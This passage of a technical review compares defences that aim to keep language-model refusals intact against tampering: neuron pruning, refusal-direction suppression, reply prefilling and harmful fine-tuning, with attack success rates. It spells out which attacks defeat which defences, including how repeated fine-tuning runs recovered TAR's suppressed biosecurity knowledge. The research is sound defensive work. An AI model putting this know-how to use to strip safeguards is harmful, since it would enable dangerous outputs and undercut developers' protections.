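Gemma-7B showed the clearest loss of ability after Mask2Shield training, with its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, falling from 33.2% to 26.5%. Phi-4 dropped from 90.2% to 88.3%, and the two small Llama models lost about two points each, though several Qwen models improved. The larger Gemma 2 9B had a stranger problem, which appeared before any neurons were removed. One automated judge gave the defended version 0.26 on the same 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.006 for the original. On other sets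 of prompts, a different judge found almost no harmful answers.

DSA did not lower any of the ability scores that Xie and colleagues reported for text models, and Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score rose from 73.6% to 80.7%. The harmless training examples came from a reasoning dataset, which may explain the improvement. ABS-Align changed most general scores by less than three points, but Llama-3-8B lost 3.7 points on science questions and Llama-3.2-3B lost 3.2 on MMLU.

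With about 3,700 neurons removed, the DSA-defended Qwen2.5-7B also still answered every harmless request in the test. This helps a developer who prunes the model to make it cheaper to run, but it also removes an obstacle for a deliberate tamperer, who needs the model to keep working.

A low count of harmful answers is not enough reason to choose a training setting. When Xie and colleagues switched off 1,000 neurons during training instead of 8,000, Qwen2.5-7B gave no harmful answers in the main test. But it answered only 32.5% of harmless requests, and it gave 168 harmful answers when a different method was used to choose which neurons to remove.

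DSA also seems to need a model that already refuses fairly well. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which handles images as well as text, it barely helped with sexual images. After neuron removal, the undefended model gave 243 harmful answers and the defended model gave 231.

The largest models in these experiments have 14 billion parameters. Shi, Chen and Shen's 320-billion-parameter model kept part of its refusal without any such training, so results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. The methods also switch off only feed-forward neurons, although *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* places most of the parameters that matter for safety in attention layers. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude fine-tuning from the attacks they defend against, and Ying and colleagues assume that the tamperer does not retrain the model, so good results against pruning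 are weak evidence of resistance to fine-tuning.

### How much of the gain comes from switching neurons off

All of these methods give a model extra safety training, which could make its refusals harder to remove even if no neurons were switched off during training. In the toy model, doubling every contribution to refusal would increase the smallest cut set from six neurons to nine without spreading refusal more widely. To separate the effect of extra training from that of spreading refusal, researchers have to repeat the training without switching off neurons, or while switching off random ones.

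| Experiment | Undefended | Same training, no neurons off | Random neurons off | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Shield, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 | 220 | 209 | 2 |
| Mask2Shield, Qwen2.5-3B | 260 | 225 | 217 | 4 |
| Mask2Shield, Llama-3.2-3B | 236 | 120 | 103 | 7 |
| ABS-Align, Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The Mask2Shield rows give the number of harmful answers out of 313, and the ABS-Align row uses the 0-to-1 score. Training with every neuron on achieved only about 13% of the full improvement in both Qwen models, compared with about 40% for ABS-Align and 50% for Mask2Shield on Llama-3.2-3B. Training with random neurons switched off was only slightly better, so the choice of neurons mattered.

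By contrast, most of DSA's apparent success came from the extra training, though the fixed mask and dropout helped. For Qwen2.5-7B, Xie and colleagues report 21 to 38 harmful answers for plain safety training and for versions with only the mask or only the dropout, and 9 for the full method. Even if plain training was the worst of those three, at 38, it achieved 89% of the full method's reduction from 279.

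One possible reason is that DSA trains on more prompts and with a higher learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. It used 2,000 harmful prompts and a learning rate of 0.00002 on the Qwen models, while Mask2Shield used 600 harmful prompts and a learning rate one-twentieth as large. Plain training could therefore have changed the model much more with DSA's settings than with Mask2Shield's. The kind of training matters too, because ordinary preference optimisation left 245 harmful answers in the same model.

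Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also varied the schedule for removing neurons. Removing them all at the start gave a score of 0.38, and removing them all and then gradually restoring them gave 0.31. Both were worse than the 0.23 for gradual removal. However, they report only one result per setting, and doubling the length of training raised the score to 0.32, so some of these differences may be noise.

In Mask2Shield, losing neurons made the three models refuse more, and matching the teacher kept them from refusing everything. Without the teacher, the models gave only 0 to 4 harmful answers, but refusal phrases appeared in 27 to 73 of their answers to 100 maths problems.

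It is less clear whether a developer needs to keep updating the list of neurons. Attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with NeuronGuard succeeded 4% of the time when the method searched for neurons again during training, and 29% of the time when it used a fixed list. But Gao and colleagues took the fixed list from SafeNeuron's search, so they changed both how and how often they chose neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that ABS-Align did not need a second search.

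### Many neurons on one direction

Xie and colleagues also suppressed a single refusal direction in their defended models, which tests whether the neurons share a common cause of failure. The counts below are again harmful answers out of 313.

| Model and training | After neuron removal | After direction suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, undefended | 279 | 299 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preference optimisation | 245 | 295 |
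| Qwen2.5-7B, DSA | 9 | 289 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, undefended | 176 | 133 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference optimisation | 22 | 55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DSA | 7 | 17 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, DSA nearly eliminated the harm from removing neurons but gave almost no protection against attacks on the shared direction. A tamperer would choose the easier attack, so the relevant change is the drop from 299 harmful answers to 289 when the shared direction is attacked. In the beta-factor model, DSA shrank the term for separate failures but left the term for shared failures almost unchanged.

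Xie and colleagues' mathematical argument for DSA does not cover this case. They show that if a tamperer removes any K neurons, the total push towards refusal falls by at most

√( K · Σ cⱼ² )

Spreading the contributions across more neurons reduces the sum of their squares, which limits the damage from losing neurons. But suppressing a direction removes every contribution along it at once, however many neurons are involved.

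Gao and colleagues assume independence outright in their proof for NeuronGuard. They suppose that a tamperer can exploit each of s safety neurons with probability α, independently of the others, and succeeds if at least one attempt works:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − α)ˢ

The proof then treats neurons that were off during training as inaccessible to the tamperer, which lowers s, but those neurons are back on in the released model. A direction shared by all the safety neurons would also break the independence assumption. The published tests of NeuronGuard don't include direction suppression, and Ying and colleagues say Mask2Shield's tests don't either.

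ABS-Align did much better. It lowered the scores after direction suppression from 0.80 to 0.08 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.75 to 0.05 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.70 to 0.09 in Qwen-3-4B. The improvement was smaller in Llama-3.2-3B, where the score fell from 0.57 to 0.30. Models trained against the loss of neurons can evidently also resist direction suppression, even though the training never suppresses a direction.

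The failure in Qwen2.5-7B may have occurred because later layers already turn movement along the refusal direction into a refusal. A neuron that learns to write to that direction therefore helps immediately, while a new mechanism would need changes in several layers before it helped. Labunets's analysis supports this explanation, since refusals that start alike push the activations along one line during training. Switching off some neurons changes which ones respond to that push, but not necessarily its direction.

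ABS-Align may avoid this because it can change more of the network. It trains every layer except the first and last, attention heads included. DSA changes only feed-forward weights, so the attention heads that write to or read from the old direction keep their original weights.

The loss function might also matter. DSA teaches the model to imitate refusals, while preference optimisation also makes harmful answers less likely, which could leave some protection after the refusal direction is suppressed. But Qwen2.5-7B still gave 295 harmful answers with ordinary preference optimisation, so the loss function can't be the whole explanation. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested their partial versions only against neuron removal, so their results don't show whether switching neurons off during training made the models resist direction suppression.

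Some of DSA's success in Llama-3.2-3B came from the model itself. Before any extra training, suppressing a direction produced 133 harmful answers in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 299 in Qwen2.5-7B. Preference optimisation then cut Llama's count to 55 without switching off any neurons. Llama-3.2-3B also had the lowest undefended score of ABS-Align's four models. Its refusals may already have depended on more than one direction, which would have helped the training. ABS-Align worked well on Qwen-3-4B, a newer and smaller Qwen model, so belonging to the Qwen family is not an obstacle in itself.

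The tests may also have failed to find the right direction in some defended models. Searching the wrong layer or token will make a model seem robust even if its refusals still depend on one direction. The search clearly worked in Qwen2.5-7B, where the models stopped refusing, so the 289 is better evidence for a shared cause than any of the low scores is against one.

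## Training refusal along several independent directions

In Qwen2.5-7B, DSA training spread refusal over many neurons, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly every test prompt after a single direction was removed. Developers can instead suppress that direction during training, so the model has to learn another way to refuse. Whether a second direction makes the model harder to tamper with depends on how the model combines the two.

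### Any direction or all of them

Knowing that a model has two refusal directions doesn't show whether a tamperer has to suppress both. If the model refuses only when both are active, it is a series system, and each direction is a single point of failure. If either direction is enough to trigger refusal, it is a parallel system, and a tamperer has to suppress both.

The table compares three toy models. Each has two perpendicular directions, r₁ and r₂, and refuses a request if the contributions along them add up to at least 6.

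| Model | Intact | r₁ suppressed | r₂ suppressed | Smallest cut set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 4 = 8, refuses | 4, answers | 4, answers | 1 direction |
| B | 7 + 7 = 14, refuses | 7, refuses | 7, refuses | 2 directions |
| C | 7 + 7 = 14, refuses | 0, answers | 7, refuses | 1 direction |

Model A has two directions but no redundancy, because it needs both to refuse a harmful request. Adding either direction alone to harmless requests would not reveal this problem. If a harmless request has a total of 2, adding 4 along either direction makes model A refuse.

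In model C, a later layer reads the amount along r₁ and writes the same amount along r₂. Suppressing r₁ therefore removes both contributions. Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular directions can depend on each other in this way in Gemma 2 2B. A researcher who suppressed only r₂ would wrongly conclude that model C had a backup.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call safeguards like A and C fail-open because they let harmful requests through after losing one part. Model B is fail-closed because it still refuses after such a loss. They argue that ordinary chat models are fail-open even if they have several refusal directions. In the four chat models they tested, suppressing one direction raised the attack success rate to 75% on average.

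### Training with one direction missing

The first method to train against this kind of loss was a response to jailbreak prompts. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that four quite different prompt attacks, when successful, all shifted a model's activations against the refusal direction. This made the activations for harmful requests more like those for harmless ones. When the researchers reset the activations along that direction to their usual value for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working.

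Coalson and Hong later found the same thing in a version of Gemma 2 9B on which one prompt attack succeeded 82% of the time. Restoring the refusal direction cut the attack's success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. Training a model to refuse without relying on this direction might therefore protect it against both tampering and prompt attacks.

The method of Yu and colleagues, ReFAT, suppresses the direction on a random share p of the harmful training requests:

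loss = p · L(refusals, direction suppressed) + (1 − p) · L(refusals, nothing suppressed) + L(helpful answers)

Training can shift the refusal direction, so ReFAT re-estimates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It suppresses the direction only during training.

The next table gives the attack success rate when the researchers suppressed the refusal direction after training. The middle column is for models trained on the same data with the direction left in place.

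| Model | Undefended | Same data, nothing suppressed | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Extra refusal training explains part of the gain in Gemma but very little in Llama. ReFAT also lowered the average success rate of the four prompt attacks, from 71% to 18% in Mistral and from 17% to 8% in Llama. The attacks that still worked on Llama often made it switch to another language or to slang, and the harmless requests used to estimate the direction contained little text of that kind.

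Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce it. Brugere and colleagues used the published settings to train eight models with ReFAT, mostly different from the original three. After direction suppression, the ReFAT models averaged 0.64 on a harm scale from 0 to 1, worse than the 0.46 for undefended models.

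### Random suppression in DeepRefusal

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepRefusal, which estimates the refusal direction once before training, then suppresses it at random places in the network during training. The method selects each layer with probability p, then suppresses the direction at each token in the selected layers with the same probability. When p is 0.5, the direction is suppressed at about a quarter of all layer and token positions. Because these positions are random, the model has to learn to restore its refusal at many points.

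The choice of p matters a great deal. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| p | Attack success after direction suppression | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Almost all of the protection appears between 0.3 and 0.5. Above 0.5, more suppression mostly adds over-refusal. Xie, Zhang and colleagues chose 0.5.

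DeepRefusal also trains on answers that start with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and then turn into a refusal, similar to Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. When trained without these examples, the model still resisted direction suppression, but it gave harmful answers 83.7% of the time when the researchers wrote the first words of its reply. So a model can have a backup for its refusal direction even though its refusal still depends on the first words of its answer.

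In another variant, Xie, Zhang and colleagues kept re-estimating the direction during training, as ReFAT does. The attack success rate after suppression was 75.8%. They found that the re-estimated directions were unstable and often didn't control refusal, so some of the training may have suppressed the wrong direction. That could be one reason ReFAT has been hard to reproduce.

DeepRefusal's results also varied between studies. For Llama-3-8B, Xie, Zhang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.2% after direction suppression. Coalson and Hong measured 16% with a direction computed from average activations and 37.5% with one found by optimisation. For Llama-2-7B, the retest gave the lower rate, at most 2.5% compared with 36.9% in the original paper. The two groups used different test prompts, but Coalson and Hong's two results for Llama-3-8B also show that a direction found by one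 method can miss a weakness that another exposes.

Both ReFAT and DeepRefusal train a model to keep refusing harmful requests when one direction is removed at a time. A model could learn to do this by relying on a second direction, which might then become the new single point of failure.

### Suppressing every direction found so far

Coalson and Hong's method, Fail-Closed Alignment, repeats the search after each round of training and never lets the model return to an earlier direction. Each round has three steps.

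First, the method searches the current model for a direction that triggers refusal when added and prevents it when suppressed, using the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues. The new direction must not be a combination of earlier ones.

Next, it suppresses all the directions found so far, at every layer and token of the harmful training examples. Suppressing them one after another would not be enough unless they were perpendicular. Take r₁ = (1, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of (5, 10). Removing r₁ leaves (0, 10). Removing r₂ from that leaves (−4.8, 3.6), which has a component along r₁ again, and later layers could read it. The method therefore replaces the k directions with perpendicular unit vectors q₁ to q_k that cover the same space, and removes them together:

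h′ = h − (q₁ · h)q₁ − (q₂ · h)q₂ − … − (q_k · h)q_k

In the last step, it trains the model to refuse anyway, by minimising

loss = L(refusals, all k directions suppressed) + λ · L(match)

L(match) keeps the model close to the original, as in Mask2Shield. It applies only to harmless requests, with nothing suppressed. The constant λ weights this term, and Coalson and Hong set it to 1.

The researchers ran ten rounds of training, each with 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones, and kept the version that did best on 50 separate harmful prompts. The original model generated the target refusals and answers, with one exception for Llama 2, which already refused too much. In Gemma 2 2B, using ready-made answers instead nearly doubled the attack success rate. The researchers suspect that such answers teach the model a new style as well as a new way to refuse.

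### Prompt tests and internal tests

The best-known result for Fail-Closed Alignment is an attack success rate of 1.6%, measured with attacks that changed only the prompt. These attacks used six methods of disguising or rephrasing a harmful request, and were tested on five models with two to 14 billion parameters. Separate tests supplied the start of the model's reply or changed its activations.

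| What the attacker changes | Models | Undefended | Fail-Closed Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 5 | 28.4% | 1.6% |
| The first words of the reply | 5 | 49.6% | 21.7% |
| One direction in the activations | 4 | 75.4% | 2.5% |

Prompt attacks succeeded against DeepRefusal 3.3% of the time on average. They succeeded 2.1% of the time against latent adversarial training, which searches for the activation change that best produces a harmful answer and trains the model to resist it. The difference between 2.1% and 1.6% fell just short of statistical significance. One prompt attack still succeeded against the new version of Gemma 2 9B 21.5% of the time, down from 82%.

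Llama 3 8B shows why the three kinds of test need to be kept separate. It had the lowest attack success rate on prompts, 0.5%, but when the researchers supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful text at least 83.5% of the time. Anyone running an open-weight model can control how its reply starts. Fail-Closed Alignment doesn't train on such openings, and the extra directions evidently didn't make this model refuse reliably once a harmful answer had begun.

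Each activation test suppressed a single direction, found by either averaging or optimisation. Three of the four models gave harmful answers at most 1.5% of the time with either method. Llama 3 8B gave no harmful answers when the direction was found by averaging, but gave them 17% of the time when it was found by optimisation.

Some of this resistance doesn't require suppressing directions during training. In the same tests, models trained only on recovery examples had an average attack success rate of about 12%, although Gemma 2 9B accounted for most of that. Xie, Zhang and colleagues had measured a rate of 77.7% for the same general approach on Llama-3-8B, but Coalson and Hong measured 2% and 16% with their two searches.

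Training on directions also helped against the removal of individual weights. Using Wei and colleagues' method, Coalson and Hong raised the attack success rate of three undefended models to at least 85% with less than an 8% loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. The defended models lost about 19% before reaching that rate. In Llama 3 8B, a loss of nearly 25% raised the rate to only 78%. A tamperer could still remove most refusals this way, but the model would be much less useful.

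### Whether the directions are independent

To test whether the new directions provide redundancy, Coalson and Hong compared two versions of Llama 3 8B. They trained one with the full method. For the other, they suppressed only the newest direction in each round, so the model could keep using older ones.

Both versions had several directions that could cause refusal. In each version, adding any one of five directions to harmless requests made the model answer fewer than 80% of them. Three of the directions cut that share below 10% in the full version, compared with one in the other version.

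As the researchers suppressed more of the ten directions from training, the comparison version's attack success rate rose steadily to 97%. It behaved like toy model A, with several real directions that it needed in combination. The full version's rate reached only 1%, even with all ten suppressed.

That is strong evidence that the full version doesn't depend on those ten directions, but weaker evidence that any one of them is enough, since something else must be producing the refusals when all ten are gone. The last five directions were also barely active on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in a way that no single direction captures. Adding a direction doesn't establish that it is enough either, because a researcher may add a different amount than the model normally supplies, as toy model A shows.

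A more demanding test would leave one direction active and suppress everything else that contributes to refusal. Another would search the finished model repeatedly, adding each new direction to those already suppressed. The published tests that suppressed several directions at once used directions identified during training, and the model had been trained to refuse with all of them suppressed. The searches of the finished models each suppressed a single direction.

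Prompt attacks provide some separate evidence that the directions differ. They weakened the five active directions in Llama 3 8B by 10% to 58%, and the pattern was not the same for every attack. Two attacks cut the first two directions by more than half but the next three by 25% to 45%. No attack switched off all five. However, someone who can edit the weights can suppress as many directions as they can find.

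### Making the direction harder to find

INSEP, the method that Brugere and colleagues developed, doesn't try to build a backup. The usual way to find a refusal direction is to subtract a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. INSEP trains the model so that the two groups overlap along that line, which makes the resulting direction a poor guide to refusal. For a direction r, it reduces

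d = (mean of r · h on harmful requests − mean on harmless requests)² / (sum of the two variances)

The model could reduce d by losing the ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Other terms in the loss prevent this by training the model to keep the original model's refusals and helpful answers, and to refuse even after a compliant opening. At each step, INSEP trains on the prompts that are currently easiest to tell apart.

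In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the gap between the two groups shrank from 5.4 standard deviations to about 0.1. A better linear classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but suppressing the direction it used barely affected refusal. The attention heads that Wei and colleagues studied likewise contained information about harm that was easy to find but that refusal didn't depend on.

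Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP with four attacks that change the weights and one that supplies the start of the reply. None of the attacks uses disguised prompts. INSEP lowered the harm score from 0.50 to 0.08, averaged over the attacks and eight models. The overlap term accounted for much of the reduction. Without it, the score for Qwen2.5-7B after direction suppression was 0.38 instead of 0.05.

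INSEP raises S, which in the earlier comparison is the effort of finding and using a shared cause, but it may not remove the shared cause. Refusal could still depend on one direction that ordinary averages no longer reveal. When the attacks could estimate the direction at any of five token positions instead of one, the worst-case harm score in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.33. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced this to 0.13. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attack that optimises a direction on the defended model, which is the kind of search that exposed a weakness in DeepRefusal.

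### The cost of more ways to refuse

If any one of several pathways can refuse a harmful request, any one of them can also refuse a harmless request by mistake. Suppose there are k pathways and each wrongly refuses a harmless request with probability f. If their mistakes are independent,

P(harmless request refused) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If five pathways each wrongly refuse 2% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they will refuse 9.6%, and ten such pathways would refuse 18.3%. To keep the total at 2% with five pathways, each one's error rate would have to fall to about 0.4%. If all five make exactly the same mistakes, the total stays at 2%, but pathways that similar may also fail together on harmful requests. Making the pathways more diverse reduces that risk but increases the share of harmless requests refused.

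One compromise would be for the model to refuse only when a request triggers at least two of the five pathways. This would reduce the share of harmless requests refused from 9.6% to about 0.4%. However, a tamperer would have to disable only four pathways instead of five, and the model would no longer refuse harmful requests that trigger only one.

The measured rates depend on the method much more than on the number of directions. The table below shows rates for Llama-3-8B on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

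| Method | Tested by | Refused before training | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Yu and colleagues | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| DeepRefusal | Coalson and Hong | 2% | 30% |
| DeepRefusal | Dashtbani and Dmitrienko | 5% | 48% |
| Fail-Closed Alignment | Coalson and Hong | 2% | 8% |
| ABS-Align | Dashtbani and Dmitrienko | 5% | 1% |

Xie, Zhang and colleagues reported 29% for DeepRefusal on a mixture of XSTest and another set. Some of that comes from the refusal data, since the same training with p set to zero gave 20%.

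Fail-Closed Alignment's headline figure of 88.5% compliance with harmless prompts averages two quite different tests. The five defended models answered 97.5% of ordinary instructions but only 79.6% of XSTest prompts, compared with 92.4% for the undefended models. Llama 2 7B did worst, with XSTest refusals rising from 28% to 54%, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 6% to 4%. Each model was tested on only 50 XSTest prompts, so one answer changes the rate by two points.

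Adding a training term that keeps answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's seems to prevent much of the over-refusal. When Coalson and Hong set the term's weight, λ, to zero, Gemma 2 2B answered only 40.8% of harmless prompts. With λ at 2, it answered 94.5%, and the attack success rate rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. ABS-Align avoided over-refusal without this term by using preference optimisation and training on ordinary requests.

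Latent adversarial training did much worse in the tests by Brugere and colleagues. It lowered Llama-3.2-1B's harm score to 0.003, but the model refused 86% of harmless requests.

XSTest results may also understate how often the methods in the table over-refuse, because all four used some XSTest prompts for training and others for testing. They may over-refuse more on sensitive topics that XSTest doesn't cover. INSEP's harmless training examples came from ordinary instructions instead. It raised the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 5.1% to 6.4% on prompts from XSTest and a second over-refusal benchmark.

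## Fine-tuning as a cause that reaches every component

Someone who wants to remove neurons or suppress a direction first has to find the right neurons or direction. Fine-tuning doesn't require this search, because each training step calculates how every weight affects the model's answers and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Backup components therefore change at the same time as the components they back up.

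### Why backups can weaken together

A training step changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight:

new weight = old weight − η · gradient

Here η is the learning rate. Suppose someone trains the toy model from earlier sections to answer harmful requests. It has 1,000 neurons whose contributions add up to 10, and it refuses if the total, T, is at least 6. The loss depends only on T, so if training can adjust each contribution cⱼ directly, every contribution has the same gradient:

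∂loss/∂cⱼ = dloss/dT

All the contributions therefore fall by the same amount. To bring the total down from 10 to 6, each has to fall by 0.004, whether the neurons contribute equally or ten of them supply most of the total. Spreading refusal evenly raised the smallest cut set from 6 neurons to 401, but it doesn't help against fine-tuning. Raising the total does, because a total that starts at 16, as in the earlier example of training with the strong neurons off, has to fall two and a half times as far.

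Independent pathways may not help much either. Suppose either of two pathways can trigger refusal, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The model answers only if neither does, so

P(answer) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

loss = −log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₂)

The loss has a separate term for each pathway, and each training step can reduce both terms. If weakening either pathway alone takes 100 steps, and the pathways use different weights, fine-tuning weakens both in about 100 steps. A tamperer who instead disables the pathways one at a time has to do the work for each separately.

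In real networks, fine-tuning changes some components more than others. For example, the gradient for a neuron's output weights depends on how active the neuron is, so very active neurons change more than quiet ones. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether spread-out refusal survives fine-tuning any longer than ordinary refusal. Nobody seems to have fine-tuned two models on harmful data, one with deliberately spread-out refusal and one with the same amount of ordinary safety training, and compared the results. The tests of DSA, ABS-Align and Fail-Closed Alignment described above instead remove parts, suppress directions or change what the model reads.

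NeuronGuard comes closest, because it trains refusal while the developer fine-tunes the model for another task. Gao and colleagues compared the gradients of the two losses as they trained a Llama model on a text-classification task. At a large share of steps the gradients pointed in opposing directions, so progress on the task would have undone some of the progress on safety. When this happens, NeuronGuard picks one of the gradients at random, g₁, and removes the part that opposes the other, g₂:

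corrected g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

The defended model reached 92% accuracy on the task, compared with 93% for an undefended one. But this correction works only while the developer controls the training. Someone who downloads the finished model can train it on the task alone, without the safety gradient that helps preserve refusal.

### Training against simulated tampering

Developers can also make fine-tuning part of the training, much as DSA does with the loss of neurons. Henderson and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as "self-destructing models", which are meant to be of little use to anyone who fine-tunes them for a harmful purpose. They worked with BERT-style models, an older type that fills in missing words instead of writing long answers. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea for modern chat models with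 a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance.

TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, and then runs two loops. The inner loop plays the tamperer: it takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it for 64 steps to undo the safeguard. The outer loop measures how unsafe the copy has become and adjusts the original model so that the next simulated attack will achieve less. Over many rounds, TAR minimises

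λ₁ · average over attacks of L(safety, attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L(retain, θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, attack(θ) for the weights after simulated tampering, and λ₁ and λ₂ for constants that set the balance between the two terms. The safety loss applies to the attacked copy, while the retain loss applies to the original and preserves its other abilities. The retain loss adds the usual next-token loss on harmless text to the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had before TAR training.

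Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the outcome of 64 training steps is very demanding, so TAR approximates it by treating the attack as adding a fixed amount to the weights. It works out which direction would make the attacked weights safer, then moves the original weights in that direction. For example, if the attack shifts a weight from 2 to 5 and 4 would be safer, TAR lowers the original 2 slightly.

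The choice of safety loss turned out to matter. Henderson and colleagues had trained their models to make the tamperer's own loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the tamperer's loss shot up for the first few simulated steps and then dropped again. For hazardous knowledge, they instead maximised the entropy of the attacked model's predictions,

H = −Σ P(token) · log P(token)

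which is highest when the model considers every token equally likely. With this loss, the simulated tamperer eventually made little progress at any of the 64 steps.

### TAR's original results

Tamirisa and colleagues mainly used TAR to suppress knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured this with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge related to weapons and hacking without asking for anything directly hazardous. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 26 varieties of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long, and averaged the results.

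| Subject | Undefended model | Next-best method, after fine-tuning | TAR, before fine-tuning | TAR, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

No earlier method had come close to this. The attacks were also about eight times as long as the 64-step attacks used in training, so TAR's protection seemed to generalize beyond them. However, TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 points on average. The biosecurity version fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, losing 30% of its advantage over guessing.

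TAR did much less for refusal. After five kinds of fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before anyone tampered with it. A defence that resists neuron removal evidently doesn't always resist fine-tuning. Circuit Breaker had resisted one kind of neuron removal well, but its average attack success rate after fine-tuning was 84.8%, worse than with no defence.

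### Repeating the tests

Independent researchers soon found that TAR's protection was much weaker than it had appeared. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the original code to repeat three of the earlier attacks on the released biosecurity model, running each five times with different random seeds. In the original results, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to only about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to that of the undefended model.

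The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate but unrepresentative. A tamperer can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If an attack works one time in five, someone who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success.

Much of the protection seemed to come from instability at the start of training. The loss spiked in the first few steps, and the sudden large changes to the weights probably damaged the model. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen the entropy loss because the alternative slowed the tamperer only at the start, but the finished model had a similar weakness. A tamperer who kept the early steps stable could recover most of the knowledge.

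The model had also retained the biosecurity knowledge that TAR was meant to remove. Qi, Wei and colleagues reasoned that if training had erased a subject, fine-tuning on unrelated text could not bring it back. Yet accuracy on the biosecurity questions largely recovered when they fine-tuned the model on text about subjects that TAR was not meant to remove. An earlier version of the model showed some of this knowledge even without fine-tuning. It scored about 25% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but more than 45% when they asked the questions in the usual chat format and read the model's written answers.

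The later version fixed that problem but overreacted to ordinary biology questions. It also answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused, so strengthening one safeguard had weakened another.

Representation noising, or RepNoise, did no better. Rosati and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise, which is meant to remove the harmful information. They reported that a defended version of Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but they had always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times, the worst run at two of three learning rates left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. Fine-tuning the defended model on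 just 100 harmless examples also restored much of its ability to answer harmful questions.

A long list of attacks can make a test look more thorough than it was. The first TAR paper listed 28, but 20 of them were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Tests this similar are likely to miss the same problems. Qi, Wei and colleagues prefer narrow claims with a clear scope, like the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

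Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed that TAR could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but they claim only "hundreds of steps" in the version of their paper published in 2025.

Casper and colleagues see the same gap across the field. Papers that introduce defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside tests support only several hundred fine-tuning steps, even for methods designed to resist tampering. The gap is smaller than it looks because the papers count examples and the tests count steps. Each step in the tests of TAR used 32 or 64 examples, so 300 steps would cover roughly 10,000 to 19,000. But even a defence that held for thousands of steps might not deter anyone, because Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack could take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

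### Leaving out the knowledge

Another way to deal with a cause that reaches every component is to use safeguards that work in different ways. One that doesn't work by refusal might survive the training that removes refusal. The most studied candidate is keeping the model from ever learning the dangerous material.

Fine-tuning can remove refusal quickly because every example trains the model to do the same thing, which is to answer. But an example about one laboratory technique teaches the model little about another, so a tamperer who wants to teach it a whole subject needs text that covers that subject. TAR and RepNoise could not force a tamperer to gather this text, because they were applied to models that had already learned the material they were meant to hide.

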